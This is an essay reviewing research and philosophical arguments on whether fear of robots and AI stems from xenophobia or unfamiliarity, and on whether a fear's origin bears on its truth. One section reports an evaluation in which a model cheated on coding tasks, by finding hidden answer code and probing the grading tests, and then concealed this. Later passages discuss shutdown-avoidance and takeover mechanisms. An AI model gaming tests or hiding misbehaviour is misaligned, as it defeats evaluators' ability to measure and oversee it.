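The first five of these studies are mostly about comfort, usually in shops. A shopper can find a robot cashier creepy without expecting it to hurt anyone. In Study 4, comfort in a shop rose by more than a point while the perceived threat to safety did not change. We therefore cannot use the shop studies to explain why somebody fears a catastrophe.

De Freitas and colleagues came closest to asking about catastrophe at the end of Study 4, when they offered to donate a dollar on each participant's behalf to one of two real organisations. Participants could choose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots or the Center for the Study of Existential Risk, which the researchers described as working to prevent the development of human-like robots. After the video in favour of robot minds, 50% chose the pro-robot society, compared with 40%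 after the other video. With 200 participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The studies also don't settle whether people are reacting to an outsider or to something new, the two possibilities in step 2, because a robot that looks human is both. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out unfamiliarity as the sole explanation for their results, but they think it is unlikely because people in Study 5 found the robots as easy to imagine as humans. However, being able to imagine something easily doesn't mean being used to it, since most people can easily imagine a dragon. *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* puts more weight on unfamiliarity, noting that people have had little contact with robots, often get their beliefs about them from the media, and often associate them with weapons.

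De Freitas and colleagues suggest that meeting robots might reduce prejudice against them, as contact often does between human groups. But a drop in fear after contact would not show whether the fear was xenophobia, fear of the unknown, or a judgement of risk, because contact could reduce all three. Someone who spends a week with a well-behaved robot may come to see it as one of the team, becomes more familiar with it, and learns that it behaves well.

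### Machines that act on their own

Pauketat and colleagues asked people directly how harmful they thought robots and AI systems could be, for example to future generations. Participants first read about a fictional assistant called Corion, which does calculations and looks things up. In Experiment 1, half of the 254 participants read that Corion could not turn itself on or act independently. The other half read that it could do both, and that when a cool breeze blew into the room, it switched itself on, stopped its calculations and started reading about wind and heat. In Experiment 2, Corion either felt nothing or enjoyed the breeze with "intense pleasure". The experiments suggested that autonomy does more than sentience to make AI seem threatening.

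Making Corion autonomous raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and so did making it sentient. The standardised effects were d = 0.28 for autonomy and d = 0.32 for sentience, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. An effect of 0.28 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would report more harm about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if autonomy had no effect.

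So these two experiments give no reason to think that autonomy is more frightening than feeling. The evidence for that comes from Experiments 3 and 4, where each participant learned both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. Autonomy raised perceived harm in both experiments, while sentience had no clear effect in either. The most likely explanation is that people in Experiment 2 had filled a gap. They read only that Corion could feel, but they also rated it as far more autonomous than the unfeeling version. Once the researchers specified Corion's autonomy, its feelings no longer added to the fear. (Pauketat and colleagues mention another possibility, that the news about AI had changed between the experiments, since ChatGPT had come out.)

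Their combined analysis of all four experiments gives sentience the larger average effect, 0.90 against 0.70. That could easily mislead here, because the average covers seven outcomes and only one of them is harm. Several of the others measure how much of a mind participants think Corion has or how they think people should treat AI. Unsurprisingly, describing something as full of feelings makes people say that it has a mind.

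The effect on perceived harm was also tiny by Experiment 4, which had 1,451 participants. Autonomy explained about 0.3% of the variation, and the result only just reached statistical significance. People disagree a good deal about how harmful AI is, and reading a page about an imaginary assistant changes their views very little.

In 2017, Jakub Złotowski and colleagues found a related effect with robots. According to Pauketat and colleagues, that study found that describing a robot as autonomous made people see more threat to human identity and uniqueness, as well as to safety and resources, and made them more willing to halt robotics research. But describing Corion as autonomous did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments where Pauketat and colleagues varied that description.

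An engineer would worry about autonomy too, but it can also make a machine safer, as when a car brakes by itself for a child the driver has not seen. The risk depends on what the machine is free to do and how well it does it. The autonomous Corion hurts nobody, but it stops work without asking, and an owner who relied on it would want to know what other tasks it might abandon.

After reading about one assistant, the participants also rated robots and AI in general as more harmful, which is harder to defend. Pauketat and colleagues compare this to judging a whole human group by one member, a familiar feature of prejudice. Generalizing from one case makes more sense with machines than with people, because copies of the same program behave alike and because one machine with a new ability proves that the ability is possible. But the assistant, Corion, is fictional, so reading about it should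 not change anyone's estimate of the harm from real systems unless they thought the description was factual.

A German survey suggests that people's fear of AI can depend on what it does and where it is used. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) asked 891 people about AI in medicine, hiring and lending. For each field, the researchers distinguished systems that recognise something, predict something, recommend an action or make the decision themselves. Respondents did not find it very threatening for an AI to diagnose an illness, predict its course or recommend a therapy, but they were more apprehensive about one that chose the treatment alone. They also found AI less threatening in medicine than in hiring and lending.

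Someone who disliked AI for being an outsider would presumably dislike it in the diagnostic lab too. These respondents seem to have cared about how much power the system had. It is less clear that they judged the risks well, because a wrong treatment is more likely to kill someone than a refused loan is. Perhaps they expected AI to bring greater benefits in medicine, or thought a doctor would still be nearby.

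### Whether people who dislike outsiders also fear robots

If fear of robots comes from a general hostility to outsiders, the people most hostile to immigrants or other races should also be the most afraid of robots. Checking whether they are is the most direct test of the xenophobia half of step 2, but few studies have done it.

The best attempt to test whether fear of robots is xenophobia is *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020). In Study 1, the researchers asked 181 people how anxious they felt about robots, immigrants, and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation. They also asked whether participants would refuse to live near people from these groups, and how far they agreed with statements such as the claim that immigrants would be as well off as Americans if they only tried harder. If fear of robots were xenophobia,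 anxiety about robots should rise with all three measures of prejudice. The correlations with robot anxiety were slightly negative, at −0.18 for anxiety about the human groups, −0.16 for refusing to live near them and −0.25 for hostile beliefs about immigrants.

The minus signs deserve little weight. Some people choose high numbers for every question, which makes any two fears look connected. To correct for this, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from each of that person's answers before at least part of the analysis. This common procedure can create negative correlations between unrelated answers. Suppose people answer five unrelated questions, and the answers to each vary equally. After the subtraction, each person's five answers must add up to zero, so a high answer to one question means lower answers on average to the others, and any two questions will have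 a correlation of −0.25. This distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, but the correlations in the study were also small.

The same procedure could have hidden a weak positive link, but probably not a strong one, because the three measures of prejudice still correlated positively with one another (0.12 to 0.52). The study is therefore decent evidence that general hostility to outsiders is not the main source of anxiety about robots, though it is poor evidence that people with this anxiety are more tolerant.

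Other research mostly supports this, but less directly. Discover, a popular science magazine, reports a 2022 survey of 659 high-school students in which those who were cynical about AI were not necessarily cynical about people. These attitudes are not the same as fear of AI or distrust of foreigners, though.

Authoritarianism, a preference for order, tradition and obedience, often goes with prejudice against minorities. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a study of attitudes to ChatGPT, describes earlier research by Asbrock and colleagues, who found that authoritarians were slightly more favourable than others to AI in self-driving vehicles and much more favourable to AI in surveillance. That is hard to explain if they see AI as an outsider. They appear to like AI when they expect it to help keep order, which suggests that they respond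 to what it does and for whom.

Political conservatives seem more hostile to robots in some studies. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights (2020)*, conservatives opposed giving rights to AI systems and robots more strongly than liberals and moderates did. But participants as a whole opposed nearly all of the proposed rights, except protection from cruel treatment. Opposing these rights does not necessarily show fear, since a person can think that a robot should not own property without being afraid of it.

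None of these studies measured both prejudice and fear of an AI catastrophe in the same people, so the claim that xenophobia explains that fear is still a guess.

A critic could accept all this and still argue that robots may have become outsiders to everyone, which would explain why xenophobes are not especially afraid of them. Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument. They say that thinking about robots makes other humans seem more alike, since Christians and Muslims disagree about religion but are both made of flesh and blood. A person might stop seeing immigrants as "them" because robots have taken their place, which is close to what the writer in Overland said about robots.

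But people also unite against dangers that involve no outsiders and no prejudice. Neighbours who have not spoken for years will fill sandbags together when the river rises. If robots bring people together, the cause could be either a shared danger or a shared outgroup.

Whether people treat robots as outsiders can also depend on which team the robots are on. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Schiffer (2023), in *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI*, review experiments in which people favoured robots that belonged to their own group. In one of them, people gave unpleasant blasts of noise to humans on the other team to spare the robots on their own. Being on the same team evidently mattered more than being human, at least when the harm was a loud noise. Robots on the team still gained only "some but not all" of the benefits of belonging, according to the title of that experiment's report.

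### Robots, jobs and immigrants

Worry about automation may also make people more hostile to immigrants. In the standard argument, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, groups become hostile when they compete for scarce resources, so if robots take some of the jobs, workers will compete harder for the rest and blame immigrants for the shortage. Several studies they cite link the threat of automation to support for anti-immigration policies.

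Their own experiments suggest the opposite. In Study 2, 323 people read either an article called "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking human jobs, or one called "Robots: Just a Fad?", about why this would not happen. Readers of the first article felt slightly less anxious about other human groups. They also named fewer groups that they would not want as neighbours, an average of 0.38 out of four, compared with 0.59 among readers of the second. In later experiments, thinking about robots made people more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders and relatives, and led them to pay different groups more equally in an economic game.

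The results of Study 2 are fragile, since both differences only just reached statistical significance. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the study also had no control group that read about something else, so the article about robots may have made people more tolerant, or the article that dismissed robots may have made people less tolerant. An experiment that takes a few minutes also cannot show what happens to a town as its factories close over ten years.

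Both findings could still be true. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, a summary of the research, explains how. When automation reduces the number of jobs gradually, nobody sees a robot take a job, and people look for someone to blame. When a particular robot replaces particular workers, those workers can see that they share a problem. If this is right, people become more xenophobic when they don't see the machines replacing workers, and less xenophobic when they do.

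PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* reports three experiments in which a sense of threat from robots slightly increased people's preference for a more hierarchical society. Psychologists call a general preference for hierarchy among groups social dominance orientation, and people who have it tend to be more prejudiced. In these experiments the preference was a result of the threat, so whether people who already have it are more afraid of robots is a separate question. The effect was weaker when people thought their society could manage robots well. That makes some sense if they were worried about losing control, because the same robot is less dangerous in a country with competent inspectors.

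This would make any correlation between xenophobia and fear of robots harder to interpret. A worker who has lost a job to a machine may resent both the machine and the immigrants who compete with him for the next job. He would then score high on both scales, although neither attitude caused the other.

### Comparisons between countries

In *Telerobotic Intergroup Contact*, a study in Israel and Palestine, the population that was colder to its human outgroup was warmer to robots. On a scale where higher numbers are warmer, Palestinians rated Israeli Jews 13 and robots 66, while Israeli Jews rated Palestinians 39 and robots 56.

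This result is some evidence against the idea that hostility to outsiders carries over to machines, but it comes from only one pair of populations. Each had particular reasons for its feelings about the other, which a theory of attitudes to robots doesn't need to explain. A difference between two populations also doesn't show how attitudes are related among the individuals in them. Among Palestinians or among Israeli Jews, the people who were coldest to the other side may still have been the coldest to robots.

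Pauketat and colleagues cite representative surveys of adults in the European Union that found growing caution about robots in health care, care for the elderly and driving between 2012 and 2017. Robots were presumably no less familiar in 2017 than in 2012, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the change. Europeans were also arguing bitterly about refugees in those years, and a defender of the xenophobia explanation might connect the two, but the surveys don't show a link. They are also too old to measure attitudes towards the AI systems that people use now.

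Kieslich and colleagues mention a cross-national survey in which people associated AI with medical progress but had reservations about privacy and job loss. One would expect such hopes and worries about a technology. They do not rule out prejudice, since people rarely give it as the reason for their worries, but the respondents were not worried about everything.

A comparison that included Japan would be a better test. Klass limited his account of the alien to Europe and the societies derived from it, so the fear he described might not exist elsewhere. De Freitas and colleagues note that in cultures influenced by Shinto, a Japanese religion, people may see souls or consciousness in objects. If people are uneasy around robots because they think robots have no soul, the difference between responses to the two labels on a photograph should be smaller in those cultures. If the difference were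 just as large, that belief would probably not be the explanation.

### "Clanker"

In 2025, "clanker" spread online as a slur for robots and AI systems. Pauketat and colleagues mention it as a sign that people are working out what social standing machines should have. People often use slurs to mark a group as outsiders, so the word seems to be strong evidence that they treat robots this way.

The slur is weaker evidence about fear, because it expresses contempt, and people can feel contempt for something they do not think could hurt them. Some people who use it may also be joking, since it lets them imitate a bigot without a human victim.

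People insulted machines long before they had much reason to fear them. Discover describes a study of Jabberwacky, an early chatbot, in which researchers read all 716 of its conversations from one day in November 2004. About 10% contained insults or offensive language, and another 11% were sexually explicit. The researchers concluded that a chatbot gives people a seemingly harmless way to break social rules.

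The same article describes people who order food from a delivery robot, wait for it to arrive, kick it and post the video. Some seem to resent robots for threatening their jobs, others to see them as "the other", and others to dislike the company that owns the robot. Kicking a robot out of dislike for its owner isn't prejudice against robots.

Researchers could use a survey to study how use of the word "clanker" relates to fear. They would need to ask people whether they use the word and mean it, how dangerous they think AI is, and how much they know about AI. If step 2 is right, people who use the word in earnest should think AI is more dangerous than equally well-informed people who don't.

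## What the origin of a fear shows about its truth

Even if psychologists proved that people fear robots because robots seem like outsiders, the robots might still be dangerous. The argument relies on its last two steps to get from the cause of the fear to a verdict on it. Step 3 is that a fear with this cause does not respond to facts about the technology, and step 4 is that the fear is therefore poor evidence of danger.

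### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a belief only by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy*, a 2021 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses the argument that we should reject smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. This argument fails because we have overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and we would have learned this even if the Nazi party had never existed.

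A bad source doesn't make a belief likely to be false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. We can conclude that a belief is false because of its source only if that source is usually wrong. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and gives the example of an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about somebody's life.

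Films, like astrologers, are unreliable guides to the future, but what they predict can still be true. In *The Terminator*, a computer starts a nuclear war and then sends a killer back in time. Nobody should expect that to happen, but these unlikely details don't count against the much vaguer claim that an advanced AI system could do great harm. Tracing someone's fear of AI to the *Terminator* films therefore doesn't show that AI is safe.

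### When a bad cause undermines a belief

Step 4 makes a more modest claim, and there is a better argument for it than the genetic fallacy. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form of a debunking argument:

1. A certain cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause does not track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

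In his simplest example, someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once she realises this, she has no reason to keep the belief. He also mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite.

Kahane's first premise corresponds to step 2 of the argument about robots, and his second to step 3. The first is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. For the first premise to hold, the cause must explain the belief so completely that nothing that tracks the truth also contributed to it.

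Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this is true, the disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had other reasons to believe. Or it may have led him to look for good reasons, which then kept him convinced.

A Popular Science essay made a similar suggestion about Stephen Hawking, claiming that he wrote his warning about AI because of *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher who becomes a dangerously powerful AI. The film may well explain why Hawking wrote the article that month, but not why he believed what he wrote. The essay also criticised him for giving no evidence that killer AI was on its way. This objection is fairer because it would apply even if he had never heard of the film.

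### Other grounds for the same belief

In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) describe Carlos, who hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Carlos then learns that Alice gives everybody an A. Bob would have got one whether he was good or not, so the grade no longer supports the conclusion. They argue that, in general, a justification is debunked when a person learns that it is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if the belief is false.

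This rule applies to each justification separately, so a belief can be justified even if its original source doesn't justify it. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine that a random cosmic event gives Gabby an unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red, though she has never seen one. Later she sees plenty of them, all red. The apples had no effect on her belief, but she now has good evidence that it is true.

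Somebody who saw *The Terminator* at ten and has been uneasy about computers ever since may be in a similar position. If she later reads test results that show real AI systems misbehaving, her belief has whatever support the results give it. If the film is all she has, she is more like Nysha, a character in an example from Korman and Locke's *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* (2021). Nysha reads that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, then learns that the book's author knew nothing about Namibia and made it up. Unless she has another good reason to believe in the butterflies, she should stop believing in them. The film's viewer has less excuse than Nysha, because nobody told her the film was true.

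People who are already afraid may look for reasons to justify their fear. Kahane distinguishes finding good reasons for a belief after the fact from rationalising it, where the search for reasons is also biased. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, says you should be very suspicious if you stop trusting a source but still believe everything it first suggested to you. One way to check for this bias is to show the evidence to people who did not start out afraid. The superforecasters were perhaps such a group, and they were much less worried than the AI experts.

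### Confidence with a bad source

Kahane points out that people on both sides of a dispute can hold beliefs with bad origins. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described people who were too calm about nuclear war. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so estimates of the damage were guesswork. People who gave low estimates could seem patriotic. They also had interests to protect. If such a war made no sense, generals would lose much of their purpose, and missile companies would lose a product that was ideal for them because each missile could be used only once.

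If these interests would have produced low estimates whatever the truth was, the estimates were not evidence for or against the claim that a country could survive a nuclear war. The same is true of an investor's belief that AI is safe, if she is sure of it only because she owns shares in an AI company.

Unfamiliarity can also make people calm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener complained that the public did not understand modern machines and so underestimated them. People assumed that a machine could produce only what its maker had put in, and that its maker could therefore always control it. Wiener answered that draughts programs could already learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

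Fiction can also make people calm about a risk. Some people dismiss the idea of an AI takeover because it sounds like a film. Without such films, they would have to consider the idea itself. Their calm comes from fiction, as does the fear they dismiss, so pointing out that origin removes the support for both.

Calm people can also have reasons, and we can check those. The Popular Science essay quotes Daniel H. Wilson, a roboticist and novelist. He thought that an AI able to walk and talk was "very fanciful" and would be overkill for any problem, but he was wrong about the talking.

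### What a story can prove

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually replied by citing *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objected that writers choose events because they make a good story. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Such an extinction may be much more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but less fun to watch. So films may make people too afraid of robot armies and too confident that the humans would win.

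A storyteller also has to settle details that a forecaster would leave open. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability. Each detail makes a plot less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of happening, the chance that they all happen is 1 in 1,024. Someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has picked one specific future out of an enormous number, without any evidence favoring it.

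Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat the *Terminator* story as a precedent, as if it had happened on some other planet. They do not literally believe it, and he notes that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when its war was due to begin. Similarly, people who have watched the Borg, the cyborg villains of *Star Trek*, expect anyone with a computer connected to their brain to be cold and unfeeling. He calls this "a racial stereotype based on literally zero evidence". So Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about AI, accepts part of the xenophobia explanation, at least for fears that come from films.

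Frightening stories about a technology can still be some evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. Suppose frightening stories about it would appear with probability 0.9 if it were dangerous and 0.6 if it were safe. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous, and 90 of those would have frightening stories. Of the 900 safe ones, 540 would have frightening stories. So 90 of the 630 technologies with frightening stories would be dangerous, which raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 14%.

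The stories raise the estimate from 10% to 14%. If they had a 0.9 probability of appearing in either case, 90 out of 900 would be dangerous and the estimate would stay at 10%, for the same reason as in the example of Alice's grading.

A lack of frightening stories would be stronger evidence than their presence. With the first set of numbers, 10 dangerous technologies and 360 safe ones would have no such stories, so the estimated chance that a technology without them is dangerous would fall from 10% to about 3%.

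Robot stories are far from independent, because writers read one another and reuse plots that sell. A hundred versions of *R.U.R.* are therefore not much better as evidence than one. By contrast, ten independent stories, each as informative as in the first example, would raise the estimate from 10% to about 86%.

It is also hard to say why the first probability should be higher than the second. When Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* in 1920, nobody had built anything like his robots, so the dangers of real ones could have influenced the play only if he foresaw something about them. He may have, since a writer can understand a lot about power and servants without knowing any engineering. But in that case he had reasons for what he wrote, and we would learn more from examining those reasons than from the number of such plays.

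Yudkowsky once caught himself making this mistake. Someone in a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much more intelligent mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had them and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was treating a fictional character's condition as evidence. Vinge's decision to write the character that way might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

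### A hypothesis from a tale

A story can still suggest an idea that turns out to be right. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are unreliable evidence about chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the structure so thoroughly that its origin is no longer a reason to doubt it.

Wiener took an idea about machines from W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple acquire a dried paw that grants wishes, and the husband wishes for £200. Their son then dies in an accident at the factory where he works, and the company offers them £200. Wiener concluded that magic in such tales grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to do the same.

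The idea does not need any magic:

1. People give a machine a goal that it can measure, as a substitute for what they really want.
2. The machine looks for whatever scores best on that goal, and ignores everything that the goal leaves out.
3. Some of the actions that score well are bad for the people who set the goal.
4. The machine finds one of these actions and carries it out before anyone can stop it.

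Wiener's 1960 article gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he can't sell all the bottles. Suppose each bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 15 cents, and customers will buy up to 6,000 a day. If the factory can make only 4,000 a day, maximum output earns the owner $200 a day. At 6,000, he earns $300. At 10,000, he spends $1,000, takes in $900 and loses $100.

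The instruction is the same in all three cases. It was a good substitute for profit while the factory was small, and became a bad one when the factory got better at following it. Wiener made the general point in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he wrote that "human impotence" had so far protected people from the full effects of their own folly.

The fourth step comes from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the words to stop it. Wiener adds that even if the words had been in his master's library, the boy might have drowned before he found them. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and correcting it, so the danger is greatest when they cannot inspect a machine's work until it has finished. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first automobile controlled by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let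 him take over.

Wiener was less careful with some of his other material. His 1960 article lists the tale of the fisherman and the genie as an example of literal-minded magic. But that genie is dangerous because he has spent centuries in a jar and has vowed to kill whoever lets him out, not because he takes anyone's words too literally.

"The Monkey's Paw" also exaggerates the danger. A literal-minded machine would choose a way of getting £200 that killed the son only if it were easier or scored better than the others. Jacobs needed the worst way of granting the wish to make the story frightening, but an engineer would want to know how often the best-scoring action is harmful.

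### Cheating in a test of an AI system

Recent tests of AI systems provide some evidence about Wiener's idea. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests AI systems, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

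METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task does not allow. In one task, the model found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to grade it.

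The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

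The case of the hidden source code fits the first three steps of Wiener's mechanism well. METR wanted to know whether the model could solve the problem, but it could measure only whether the answer was right. The model found a way to get the right answer without solving the problem. It then used that method, and METR had to decide afterwards how to score such attempts.

But some of the cheating broke the instructions as written. The father in the story forgot to say that he wanted his son to live, while some of METR's tasks ruled out the methods that the model used. Adding missing conditions to the instructions may not be enough if a model breaks the rules it already has. The model may have cheated because its training rewarded it for passing tests whether or not it followed the rules, but METR did not establish this. METR also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often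 models cheat.

METR reports that the model also concealed misbehaviour, which a monkey's paw does not need to do. The same mechanism could explain the concealment, since cheating scores better when nobody notices it. But it could also be a problem that Wiener did not foresee.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so obvious, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. This looks like the reasoning that makes the shoggoth idea impossible to disprove, but METR says that deep access to a developer's internal systems would help settle the question.

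The origin of METR's report also affects how far readers can trust it, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review, but also that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust oversight. Readers therefore have some reason to discount the reassuring findings, which OpenAI would have liked in any case, but less reason to discount the findings of cheating, which OpenAI had no obvious interest in advertising.

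The tests show that a machine can satisfy a measurement while defeating its purpose, but not how much harm this would do elsewhere. METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. The cheating METR described spoiled a measurement but hurt no one, unlike the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face the following month.

### Taking the character out

Readers can do with other stories what Wiener did with "The Monkey's Paw". They can write down what causes the harm, then remove the character, including its feelings, looks and wickedness. If what remains still explains why the harm would happen, it is a hypothesis that somebody could check. If nothing remains, the story gives us no reason to expect the harm.

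| Story | The danger in the story | What remains without the character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The Monkey's Paw" | A wish for money costs the couple their son | A machine that pursues a stated goal ignores whatever the goal leaves out |
| The fisherman and the genie | The genie resents his imprisonment and vows to kill his rescuer | Nothing |
| *R.U.R.* | The robots hate humanity | Nothing |
| *The Terminator* | A defence computer sees all people as a threat | A machine that people switch off cannot finish its task, so it may do better by stopping them |
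| *Frankenstein* | The creature's children become "a race of devils" | Two populations that need the same land and food may be unable to coexist, as in the competition model |

In *R.U.R.*, the scientist Dr Gall explains the revolt by saying that he made the robots more like people, and now "They hate the whole of mankind". But being conscious or like a person doesn't make anyone hate humanity, and without the hatred the robots have no reason to kill everybody. Čapek also has the factory's commercial director, Busman, offer another explanation. *Popular Science* takes him to mean that the company has produced too many robots, and that their numbers alone could destroy humanity without any malice. Because this explanation doesn't depend on hatred, a critic could reject Gall's explanation and still investigate Busman's.

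Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of hatred, so a model might imitate a vengeful character and act as that character would. This mechanism could still support the idea of a hateful robot, but it is a different claim from Gall's, and it remains a guess until researchers test it by looking for such behaviour.

Passing the test isn't evidence that a danger is real, either. The idea about switching machines off is no more likely to be true because it appears in a successful film. To check it, researchers would have to give AI systems a task, arrange for someone to shut them down before they finish, and see what they do.

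The test also applies to friendly robots. Eando Binder's Adam Link is safe because he wants to serve people, and nothing in the story would stop a robot of the same design without his good nature from hurting someone. Asimov's First Law does better, because it is a safeguard that an engineer might try to build. But the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" take control because they follow that law so thoroughly. The story works much like "The Monkey's Paw", and Asimov published it ten years before Wiener's article.

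## Whether fear of advanced AI is a form of othering

The economist Robin Hanson says that people worried about advanced AI are "othering" it. He expects AIs to become very capable and eventually to dominate the economy, but in two essays in 2023 he argued that people have no good reason to fear this more than other kinds of change.

### Hanson's charge

Hanson wrote *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* for Quillette after thousands of people had signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research and Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. He thinks fear of AI is probably part prejudice, because "some recoil from the very idea of a metal mind". He attributes the rest to fear of change, which is stronger because nobody knows what future AIs will be like. This uncertainty leads people to have many different fears, so answering one leaves the others in place.

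These causes match the two halves of step 2, hostility to outsiders and fear of the unknown. Hanson, an economist, explains othering as a way for people who expect a fight, or a chance to dominate, to present a united front by refusing to trade or negotiate with the other side. He thinks that in the last few centuries people have usually done better by trading with their enemies than by trying to isolate or destroy them. He also warns that fear could cause a revolt if it leads people to enslave AIs that can resent it. Frankenstein's creature similarly became dangerous after people feared and rejected it.

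Hanson's own forecast is of mostly gradual change under ordinary law, with many organisations competing to supply AIs that behave as customers want. It depends on three premises:

- Developers monitor and test their AIs in detail, because this is cheap and because they are liable for damage and embarrassment.
- When an AI misbehaves, its developer and its customers bear most of the cost.
- A violent takeover is hard to coordinate, and whoever starts one has to fear being the victim of the next.

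To illustrate the last premise, Hanson points out that working adults could band together, kill all retirees and take their property. He says economists think such things are rare mainly because of the threat of punishment and disapproval, not because of kindness. If that is right, AIs could live peacefully with people without caring about them.

Hanson wrote *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* after inviting people with a range of views to discuss AI with him. He concluded that the best single explanation of their disagreement was how partial each felt towards humans over AIs. People who are partial to their own race or nation tend to think badly of outsiders' abilities and motives, and to believe that each side's members all share some essence. Hanson says people who are partial to humans do the same with AIs.

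Hanson also suggests that the partiality comes from evolution, which favoured loyalty to particular factions that helped people to have descendants. In his account, human minds generalised this into favouring their own side more strongly the more different the rival side feels. AI feels about as different as anything can, so people react to it very strongly. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, because the evolutionary pressure that produced the loyalty does not apply to new kinds of mind.

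This is a debunking argument, so it works only if the evolved loyalty explains the fear with little contribution from evidence. It also fails to distinguish partiality's effect on what people value from its effect on what they predict. A mother who rescues her own child from a fire before her neighbour's is partial, but she need not misjudge how fast the fire is spreading. Similarly, two people could agree about how likely AIs are to replace humans, and only one of them might mind. A reader of Overcoming Bias suspected that Hanson differed from people who fear AI in his values, not in the outcome he predicted. Hanson did not seem to deny that AI would eventually bring about the end of biological humans, but he regarded the AIs as descendants.

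### What the clustering of opinions can show

Hanson's main evidence for partiality is that opinions about AI cluster. In his experience, people who expect AIs to be selfish and deceptive also tend to place little moral value on AIs' experiences, to think future humans will change only slowly, and to expect AIs to coordinate a revolt. He says these correlations would be "puzzling and hard to explain" if partiality were not an important cause.

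But one belief about AI could produce the same correlations. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, half think training an AI to do human jobs gives it human-like values and half doubt it. Among the doubters, 80% expect AIs to deceive people and 80% expect AIs to seize property. Among the others, 20% expect each. Suppose also that the two expectations are unrelated within each half.

Then 32 of the doubters (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 2 of the others (50 × 0.2 × 0.2) hold both expectations, which makes 34 people. Half of the 100 hold each expectation, so only 25 would hold both if the two were unrelated. The correlation is 0.36, although nobody in the example has any feelings about machines. It would be the same whether the doubters were right or wrong about training, and also if the two halves differed in how much they disliked AIs instead of in what they believed about training. So partiality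 isn't needed to explain the clusters, and we can't tell from them whether they come from a feeling, a sound belief or a mistaken one.

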